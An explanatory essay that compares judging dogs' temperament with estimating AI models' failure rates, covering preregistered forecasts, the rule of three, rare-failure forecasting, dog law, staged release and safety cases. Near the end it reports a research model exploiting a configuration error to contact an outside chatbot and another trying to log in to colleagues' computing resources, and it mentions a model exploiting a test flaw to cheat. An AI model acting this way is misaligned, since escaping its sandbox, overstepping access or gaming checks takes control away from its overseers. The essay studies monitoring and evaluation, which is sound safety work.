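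Preregistration gives some protection against wishful reporting. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the scored forecasts without knowledge of the outcomes, but not entirely before release. Afterwards they found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. In one, someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look far worse than it was. They corrected both mistakes and published the less flattering result. An owner filling in a surrender form has no similar check on their answers unless the shelter follows up on the dog.

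Powell and colleagues' other explanation, that owners do not recognise a problem, also applies to AI developers, who count only the kinds of misbehaviour they have named. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy among its release tests in April 2025, so even an honest report of those tests would have left it out. The audit in step 3 is meant to fill such gaps, although another OpenAI model may miss the same problems that OpenAI does.

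Outsiders can do a weaker version of the same check with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each new model, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time. That accuracy is modest, but an independent auditor could use the method to spot a developer's figure that was wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has shown that it works as well for other companies' models, or for agents.

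### When an earlier model's record still applies

A developer can estimate how well a predecessor's rates apply to a new model from how much the rates changed at earlier releases. In 14 of the 27 comparisons of forbidden content across three GPT-5 releases, the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and in four it changed by a factor of three or more. A developer that assumed no change would usually have been roughly right but would have had no warning of the exceptions. These models all belong to one series from one company, and a model with a new design or a new kind of training could differ more.

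Replaying the same conversations with both models gives more direct evidence. Any flaw in the simulated environment should affect both models similarly, so the ratio of their simulated rates may be more trustworthy than either rate alone. The developer could multiply the old model's real rate by this ratio to forecast the new model's rate. For hateful content, GPT-5.2 had a real rate of 17.8 per 100,000, and the simulated rates were 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. This gives a forecast of 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3 = 31, which is closer to the real 39 than the simulation's 25 or the no-change forecast of 18. Over all nine kinds of forbidden content, the typical error would have been a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.65 for assuming no change. Nine cases examined in hindsight are weak evidence, but the method takes almost no extra work to try on the next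 release.

The age of the record also matters. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between successive models. Some of this variation came from updates to the model's standing instructions, and some probably came from changes in what users wanted. A developer that averages over several months may therefore be describing how people used the model in the past. Williams and colleagues now think they should have relied on the most recent conversations.

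Old conversations cannot show what a model will do with tools that its predecessor lacked. Even with familiar tools, the stand-in for the software works best when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because the stand-in can then reuse the original replies, but it has to generate more new replies when the model acts very differently.

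## What failure-free trials show about rarer failures and unseen conditions

Many records contain no failures. An owner may truthfully write on a surrender form that the dog has never growled at anyone, and a developer may replay a million old conversations with a new model and find nothing wrong. Each record puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

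Suppose a dog growls or bites on a share *p* of the occasions when somebody handles it. The probability that it stays calm *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gets smaller as *p* gets larger. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

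This is the rule of three. Its origin is unknown, but medical researchers were discussing it by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Drug companies use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If people have handled a dog 100 times and it has always stayed calm, the bound is 3%, so the dog could still growl or bite about three times in the next 100 handlings. If a model has had a million conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in a million, which allows up to 3,000 failures over a billion more conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the clean record alone.

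More generally, after *n* failure-free trials, the expected number of failures in *N* later uses could still be as high as 3*N*/*n*. To get this limit below one, an assessor needs more than three times as many failure-free trials as later uses. For a dog that people will handle 10,000 times, that means more than 30,000 calm handlings.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the chance that a clean run continues. If we start with no idea of the failure rate, then after *n* clean trials the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is *n*/(*n* + *m*). By this formula, a dog that has stayed calm for 100 handlings has an even chance of staying calm for another 100. A model that has had a million conversations without a failure has about one chance in 1,000 of getting through another billion.

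Most assessors do know something before testing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, this knowledge counts as *b* extra clean trials, and the probability becomes (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). For an even chance that the next billion conversations are all clean, the developer's earlier knowledge would have to count as another 999 million clean conversations. An assessor who wants assurance of a very low failure rate must therefore almost believe the rate is that low before testing starts.

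### What the rule assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the subject stays the same and the conditions match those of later use.

Trials on dogs are seldom independent. The 100 handlings may come from ten sessions with one volunteer. If the dog is either relaxed or tense for a whole session, there are only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. A developer makes a similar mistake if it gives a model 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each and counts the million replies as independent trials. The replies are strong evidence about those prompts, but if some prompts nearly always cause a failure and others never do, the developer has tested only 1,000 cases. Up to 3 in 1,000 of the prompts that users write could then nearly always cause a failure.

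A dog also changes during and after the trials. Gentle handling may teach it to accept being handled, or it may develop a sore ear next year. A model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed unless the developer retrains it, but the developer may also change its standing instructions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Suppose a developer finds a failure after 900,000 clean conversations, retrains the model and then runs 100,000 more without a failure. Those 100,000 conversations support an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000 for the new version, rather than the 3 in a million that a million clean conversations would support.

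Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The bound is also looser for part of the record than for the whole. If 1,000 of the million clean conversations were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh is 3 in 1,000, and if none were, the record gives no bound for Welsh.

The rule also holds only if every failure is detected. When a study reports that a drug had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only a share *s* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*). With a grader that catches 20%, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, a million conversations with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 in a million.

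### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for such rates would take. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours.

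| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Even then, one failure would be too little data for a good estimate.

Repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that, by its 40th failure, had been tested for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that retrains a model against each failure it finds may face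 the same diminishing returns.

A developer could also point to its past successes. If its last eight models were all safe enough and it has no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for *n* successes in a row, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives a 90% probability that the next one will be too. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

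AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run many thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing takes about 16 days. But a popular AI model receives inputs far more often. If it has a billion conversations a day, bounding its failure rate at one in a billion takes three billion test conversations without a failure. That requires about as much computing as three days of public use, which is expensive but feasible.

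Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but longer tests make doubts about the test equipment, and about whatever decides if an output is correct, more important. For an AI developer, a grader usually makes that decision. Even if it wrongly flagged only one clean conversation in 100,000, staff would have 30,000 false alarms to resolve before they could call three billion conversations clean. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. That seems compatible with the older papers, which rule out certain combinations of failure rate and budget.

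### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only failures discards information about how likely each request is to cause one. A model may refuse two requests for a dangerous recipe, even though it would answer one of them once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

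They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the probability that the model's reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and rank the queries. According to the statistical theory of extreme values, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

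which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line to rarer queries. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, they find the score at which *S*(ψ) = 1/*n* and convert it back into a probability.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 test queries. For simplicity, it draws the line through two points instead of ten.

| Riskiest query in | Probability that it elicits the behaviour | Source |
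|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴ and then about 10⁻²·⁷. A developer that sampled one reply per query would probably have seen all 1,000 queries refused.

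The fitted line also gives the probability of at least one failure when users send each of *n* queries once. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of causing a failure, this is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). It can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause one. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure together have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

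Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

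The 34% of forecasts that were too low are a serious weakness because they give false reassurance, though some were presumably only slightly low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off, mostly for tiny probabilities. For most of the work, the researchers measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any reply containing a telltale keyword, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

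These tests drew both sets of queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

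A rare kind of input can cause such errors. In one experiment, a model has to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts are optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contains none, while the 891 later prompts usually contain at least one. When the test set contains no attacks, a line through its highest scores describes only ordinary prompts. If the model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, a better way of drawing the line won't help.

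Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test set would match the results on the deployment set. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to leak the password. But developers can train this way only on kinds of input they already have.

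### Measuring rarer failures with fewer samples

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, but estimating these by sampling replies until a rare failure appears is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies far more often. It then weights each harmful reply by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is (50/1,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would probably produce no harmful ones.

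The method requires access to the model's internals and depends on a judge to recognise harm. Even so, the results show that a single harmless reply is weak evidence that a model is safe. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it replied 10,000 times to each.

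Rewording a request also had a large effect. The model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion probability of giving a harmful reply to one request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the risk of unseen wordings well, but they apparently split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had wordings in both halves. Forecasting the risk of a new wording of a familiar request is easier than forecasting the risk of a new request.

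*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare behaviour in steps, without access to the model's internals. The researchers looked for very long replies, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest 10% of replies exceeded 878 tokens (words or pieces of words). They varied the prompts behind those replies to get more like them, and the longest 10% of the new set exceeded 1,719 tokens. After another round, that cutoff was 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares puts the chance of a 20,000-token reply at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The process took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many would have produced only about one such reply.

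The estimate depends heavily on how the prompts are generated. For one Nvidia model, it was 54.5% with one method and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. Their prompts are strings of randomly chosen tokens, so they have little in common with what people write.

A developer may also want to read rare failures before users meet them. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a billion replies from a small model to collect genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, then compared more efficient ways of producing such examples. Telling the model to misbehave took little computation, but the results were unlike its natural failures, so a developer that studies them may prepare for the wrong kind of failure. Training the model on genuine failures worked better, but required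 finding enough of them first. No method was both efficient and faithful to the model's natural failures.

These estimates are hard to check when the true rate is tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

### Growls as near misses in dogs

An assessor can't repeat the same situation with a dog 10,000 times to measure its elicitation probability. But dogs may provide a graded signal, because many stiffen or growl before they bite. If growls work like high scores in Jones and colleagues' method, a shelter could learn about the risk of bites by observing dogs that have never bitten anyone.

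Eshra and colleagues' calculation works because every reply that reaches 20,000 tokens must first pass 8,118, but a dog can bite without ever having growled. In the survey by Guy et al., 41% of dogs had growled or snarled and 15.6% had bitten. If every biter had also growled, 38% of the growlers would be biters and none of the other dogs would. If growling and biting were unrelated, 15.6% of both groups would be biters. The survey's figures fit either case, but the true relationship is probably somewhere in between, because dogs can bite in play without warning.

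Other studies give mixed evidence. Bollen and Horowitz linked mild signs in a test to later aggression, as did Donaldson. But in McGuire's study, three of the four dogs that snapped or bit over valued objects had passed a test that flagged dogs even for stiffening.

A growl therefore suggests a higher risk, but the absence of a growl is weaker evidence that a dog is safe. None of these studies measured enough dogs, often enough, to fit a line from stiffening to serious bites. To do so, researchers would have to record each dog's strongest reaction in many handlings, then follow the dogs long enough to see bites. They would also need to know whether dogs that bite without warning are common.

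Engineers use a similar idea when they overload a bridge to show that it can carry normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this seldom works for software, which fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. This kind of test probably suits dogs better, because fear and pain come in degrees. AI models can be more like other software. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, resisted most deliberate temptations to cheat but exploited an accidental flaw.

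Warning signs can also become unreliable if people train against them. An owner who punishes growling may end up with a quieter dog that is just as likely to bite. Schwarzer and Niekum raise the same concern about models, since one trained to lower its risk score at the start of a reply might leak the password later in the reply. They checked longer replies and found no leaks from the trained model.

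Many kinds of AI misbehaviour have no warning sign like a dog's growl. Xun and colleagues note that an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Repeated sampling can still show that one prompt is riskier than another, but only among prompts the developer has thought of.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

The overall failure rate is a weighted sum of the rates in conditions that the tests covered and conditions that they did not. If *u* is the share of use in unseen conditions, then

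overall rate = (1 − *u*) × rate in seen conditions + *u* × rate in unseen conditions.

A million trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate in conditions like those tested. Suppose 0.1% of use is unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because users have connected the model to a new tool, and the model fails one time in 100 there. These uses alone add 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, to the overall failure rate. The next table shows what happens if the developer runs more of the same tests.

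| Clean trials | Seen part, at most (per million uses) | Unseen part (per million uses) | Total, at most (per million uses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 10 | 10.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | 10 | 10.003 |

Testing a thousand times as much lowers the upper bound on the failure rate by less than a quarter. Over a billion conversations, the conditions not seen in testing would still produce about 10,000 failures.

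This does not happen if the tests are a random sample of future use. In that case, about 1,000 of the million test conversations would involve the new tool and about ten would fail, so the developer would discover the problem. A large random sample can miss only very rare kinds of use. But nobody can sample future conversations, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to a model and that users may put it to new uses as its abilities grow. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the tests and real use are almost identical by standard statistical measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

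For a dog with a short record, the risk from conditions already seen may be larger than the risk from unseen ones. Suppose adults have handled a dog 100 times without a growl, toddlers will do 1% of the handling in its next home, and it would growl at a toddler half the time. The record limits the risk from adult handling to at most about 3%, and toddlers add 0.5%. After 3,000 handlings by adults without a growl, the risk from adult handling is at most 0.1%, but toddlers still add 0.5%. The formula also counts all growls equally, although a growl at a toddler is more worrying than one at an adult.

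The assessor does not know the failure rate in unseen conditions. Without other information, they must allow for a rate of 100%, so these conditions could add as much as *u* to the overall failure rate. If 0.1% of use is unlike the tests, that is up to 1,000 failures per million uses. The developer can lower this figure by testing the missing conditions, keeping the model out of them, or finding good reasons to think that its behaviour will carry over to them.

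More trials in the old conditions can't replace such evidence. Two models could behave identically in every condition the tests cover, even if in all other conditions one never fails and the other always does. Both would produce the same clean record even after a trillion trials, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

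## From assessment to decision: dangerous-dog rulings, conditional release and safety certificates

However often a dog has behaved well, its record can't rule out serious aggression in a situation it has never met, but a court or shelter still has to decide what happens to it. Judges and officials call a dog dangerous on three main grounds: what it has done, its breed and how it behaved in an official test. According to Schoening, many countries have relied on the last two, by banning certain breeds and giving temperament tests to dogs of all breeds.

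### What the dog has done

Under the common law's one-bite rule, an owner who knew or should have known that a dog was dangerous must pay for any injury it causes, even if nobody can prove the owner was careless. Despite the rule's name, an earlier growl can be enough to establish that knowledge, and a careless owner can be liable even for a first bite. Many American states have replaced the rule with stricter ones. In California, owners are liable if their dog bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, whatever the dog's history.

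Besides these rules on who pays, there are rules on what happens to the dog, which are usually graded. California's Food and Agricultural Code has two main grades.

| Finding | What the dog did without provocation | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially dangerous | Bit a person without causing severe injury, or twice in 36 months made somebody defend themselves away from its owner's property | The owner keeps it indoors or in a secure yard, and elsewhere on a strong leash held by a responsible adult |
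| Vicious | Killed or severely injured a person, or carried on as before after the first finding | Officials may put it down if its release would be a significant threat to the public, and otherwise set conditions |

A dog listed as potentially dangerous comes off the list after 36 months without another incident. But if its owner obeyed the order, the dog spent those months behind a fence or on a leash. Its clean record is therefore evidence of how it behaves under restrictions, which end when it comes off the list.

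In England and Wales, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to let any dog be dangerously out of control. A reasonable fear that the dog will injure somebody is enough. The court can then make a "contingent destruction order", under which the dog is destroyed unless its owner keeps it under proper control, for example with a muzzle and a lead. To decide whether the dog is a danger, the court considers its temperament, its past behaviour and whether the owner is a fit person to have it.

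Some evidence suggests that graded orders work. Oswald (1991), in *Report on the potentially dangerous dog program*, described a scheme in Multnomah County, Oregon, that matched restrictions to what each dog had done. The share of dogs that caused another injury fell from 25% before the scheme to 7% under it. This is another before-and-after comparison, and putting down the worst dogs would also lower the figure. Even without the scheme, three quarters of the dogs that had already hurt somebody did not do so again, as far as the county knew, so a record of injury is a better reason to require a leash than to kill the dog.

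If rules like these applied to AI, as Nichols wants, they would have to specify whether a new version of a model inherits the old version's record. Dog law doesn't have to answer this question, but it would come up every few months for a developer that replaces its model that often.

### What breed it is

The 1991 Act also bans certain types of dog. The original list had four types, including the pit bull terrier, and the government added the XL Bully after a series of fatal attacks. Since February 1, 2024, it has been illegal to own an XL Bully in England and Wales without a certificate of exemption. Exempt dogs must be neutered, microchipped and insured, and must wear a muzzle and a lead in public. Officials identify the type by appearance and size rather than parentage, so a male under 20 inches at the shoulder falls outside the ban.

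Duffy, Hsu and Serpell (2008), in *Breed differences in canine aggression*, collected C-BARQ questionnaires from 1,521 members of American breed clubs and 3,791 people online. In both samples, breeds clearly differed in average aggression towards strangers, owners and other dogs. Among the 11 club breeds, the widest gap was in aggression towards strangers, between Dachshunds and Siberian Huskies (1.55 standard deviations). If the scores followed bell curves, which they did only roughly, a randomly chosen Dachshund would outscore a randomly chosen Husky 86% of the time. The figure for the widest gap in aggression towards owners is 66%. Most pairs of breeds differed by less.

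Breed is much less informative about an individual dog. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* (Morrill and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and sequenced the DNA of over 2,000. Breed explained about 9% of the variation in behaviour between dogs. It was almost useless for predicting how easily frightening or annoying things provoke a dog, the trait in the study closest to aggression. Breeding within a breed matters too, since Duffy and colleagues found that English Springer Spaniels from show lines were more aggressive than those from working lines.

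In Duffy and colleagues' survey, the breeds that most often bit or tried to bite people included Dachshunds, Chihuahuas and Jack Russell Terriers. No government bans these breeds, and none should. The case for bans is about how much damage a bite does. A large, powerful dog can kill an adult, so it may deserve restrictions even if it is no more likely to bite than a Chihuahua. That is reasonable, but bite statistics are a poor way to decide which breeds to restrict. Duffy and colleagues point out that bites by large dogs are more likely to reach a doctor and so be counted, that often nobody knows how many dogs of the breed live in the area, and that witnesses may get the breed wrong.

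Results from Lower Saxony, in Germany, directly test a breed list. Dogs of the listed breeds had to take a temperament test, and Schalke and colleagues (2008), in *Is breed-specific legislation justified?*, reported that 95% of 415 such dogs reacted appropriately. Ott and colleagues (2008), in *Is there a difference?*, gave the test to 70 golden retrievers, and only one reacted inappropriately. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few retrievers, a real difference of this size would probably have gone undetected. If retrievers really failed 5% of the time, a sample of 70 would contain one failure or none about 13% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with listed dogs being as likely to fail as retrievers, or several times as likely. The test also did not measure how badly a dog would injure somebody.

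The state has since dropped its list. Under its current law, officials investigate a dog of any breed after a report of aggression. If they declare it dangerous, its owner needs a permit, which requires the dog to pass a temperament test.

Evaluations of breed bans give mixed results. *Effectiveness of breed-specific legislation* (Raghavan et al., 2013) reports that hospital admissions for dog bites in the Canadian province of Manitoba fell from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year after pit bull bans. Admissions also fell in Winnipeg, which had a ban, relative to Brandon, which did not. In Odense, Denmark, Nilson and colleagues (2018) found that a national ban had no effect on the number of dog bites treated in hospitals. If the banned breeds cause a small share of all bites, preventing all of their bites would barely change the total.

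It will be hard to tell whether the XL Bully rules have saved lives. Deaths from dog attacks in England and Wales have mostly been in single figures each year. If eight people died in the year before a ban and four in the year after, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 19% of the time. Tens of thousands of exempt XL Bullies stayed with their owners, so any comparison up to 2026 mainly measures the effect of muzzles, leads and neutering. We won't see the effect of having no such dogs until the exempt ones have died of old age. Because owners have to muzzle them only in public, the rules do little to protect the people who live with them.

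The response matters as much as the prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50,000 dogs of one type cause five deaths a year. That is one death a year for every 10,000 dogs, or one for every 1,000 dogs over a ten-year life. Killing 1,000 dogs to prevent one death is a very different proposal from making 1,000 owners muzzle their dogs, though both rest on the same forecast.

### Three official tests of the same dogs

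An individual test at least assesses the dog in question, but another test may give a different answer. The National Canine Research Council's *Evaluating aggressive behavior in dogs* describes a 2008 study by Bräm and colleagues, who put 60 dogs through three tests then commonly used in Switzerland. Two of the tests had legal force for certifying owned dogs as safe or potentially dangerous.

| Test | Legal force | What it involves |
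|---|---|---|
| American Staffordshire Terrier Club | Yes | Nine parts, including commands, encounters with people and a dog, and a walk on a quiet road |
| "Halterprüfung" (owner's examination) | No | Leaving a game when called, distractions, chickens and goats, and a chaotic crowd of people and dogs |
| Canton of Basel-Stadt | Yes | A shorter test, in which the dog walks past kennels and meets another dog off the leash |

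The tests normally use different scoring systems, so the researchers had the assessors rate every dog from 1 (friendly or neutral) to 5 (attack without warning). The researchers also varied the order of the tests, and no assessor saw another's scores.

Agreement between the three tests was poor, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.135 for behaviour towards people and 0.133 for behaviour towards dogs. Most dogs were friendly in all three tests, and the disagreement was about the rest. Among the 23 dogs that scored 2 or more for behaviour towards people in at least one test, the owner's examination gave significantly different results from each of the other two tests.

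When few dogs are aggressive, two tests can agree on most dogs and still have a low kappa. Suppose each test flags ten of 60 dogs, and three dogs are flagged by both. The tests agree on 46 dogs (77%), but they would agree on about 43 by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Of the 17 dogs that fail at least one test, 14 would get a verdict that depends on which test the authorities used.

The National Canine Research Council concludes that the results call into question the use of such tests to decide how people may keep their dogs. That seems right, though the comparison between the two tests with legal force was inconclusive. A score of 2 covers fear without aggression, so the study does not show how many dogs would have passed one official test and failed the other. Each test also had its own assessors, and no dog took the same test twice, so some of the disagreement may come from the assessors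 or from the dog's mood that day. An owner whose dog failed could object to any of these causes.

### When assessors cannot predict

Many shelters therefore look for more evidence and limit the harm from a mistake. Unless a dog showed egregious aggression in a test, the ASPCA wants reports from several sources before a shelter euthanizes the dog. Maddie's Fund lists these sources as the previous owner, the person who found a stray, the examination on arrival, staff and volunteers, walks and playgroups, foster homes, and the formal test.

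A foster trial shows how a dog behaves in a home while the shelter can still reverse its decision. Sheila Segurson (formerly D'Arpino), research director at Maddie's Fund, fostered dogs that had done poorly in tests and says they often behaved very differently in her home. She is a veterinary behaviour specialist and chose which dogs to take, so her experience does not show how often tests are wrong. But staying in a home does seem to lower a dog's stress. Gunter and colleagues (2019) found that shelter dogs' levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell during a night or two in a foster home and rose again when the dogs returned. Nobody seems to have measured how well a foster trial predicts bites.

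Muzzles and leads can be used without predicting whether a dog will bite. A dog in a well-fitted muzzle can hardly bite anyone, whatever its temperament, but this protection depends on the owner using the muzzle.

The effect of disclosure to adopters also depends on what people do. Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues followed food-guarding dogs after adoption and found that few guarded anything at home. But every adopter had received instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much the instructions helped.

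Reassessing a dog after training or a few quiet weeks can save it if it was only frightened. But a shelter that retests dogs until they pass will eventually pass some dangerous ones by luck. If a test misses 40% of aggressive dogs and each attempt is independent, 78% of aggressive dogs will pass at least once in three attempts. The shelter should therefore count all the results, including the early failures.

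### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI published its counterpart to these measures, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that a model passes through three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Nearest counterpart for a dog |
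|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Kennel |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring | Foster home |
| External deployment | The public | The model's training, filters and investigation afterwards | Adoption |

OpenAI relies on isolation at first because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once employees start to use the model, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. In this respect, the middle stage is riskier than a foster home, where a dog meets fewer people than it would after adoption. During the employee trial, the model may have access that no customer would give it.

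OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models in the first two stages. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters more, because most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order.

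OpenAI has also tested whether better monitoring would have caught past misbehaviour by replaying a small set of tasks in which a model had acted against its instructions or interests during internal use. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. In one missed case, a model tried to log in to other employees' computing resources for no good reason. The result is encouraging but may overstate how well the safeguards work, because their designers could have learned from incidents like these, just as a shelter could design a test around last year's bites and then try it on the same dogs.

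Releasing the model to a small share of the public first would catch some failures while fewer people are exposed to them, provided someone notices them. Suppose a failure occurs once in five million messages. A million users who each send ten messages would see about two failures, while a billion such users would see about 2,000. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group of users before release, and those users liked it.

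A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from all users, as OpenAI did with that version in about a day. A shelter cannot do this with dogs it has placed, nor can a developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download.

Developers also restrict models for what they can do, much as governments restrict large dogs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore requires stronger safeguards for it. This makes sense even if Astra has never misused the ability, just as it can make sense to muzzle a very large dog that has never bitten. The evidence for restricting Astra is better than the evidence for restricting a dog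 by breed, because OpenAI tested Astra itself instead of inferring its abilities from related models.

### Safety cases

A developer has to turn this evidence into a decision. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They state the main claim, such as "this reactor will not release radiation under the following conditions", and break it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check.

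*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The first three correspond to a dog that has no teeth, one that wears a muzzle, and one that can be trusted with children. The third is hardest to support because it depends on how the model behaves in untested conditions.

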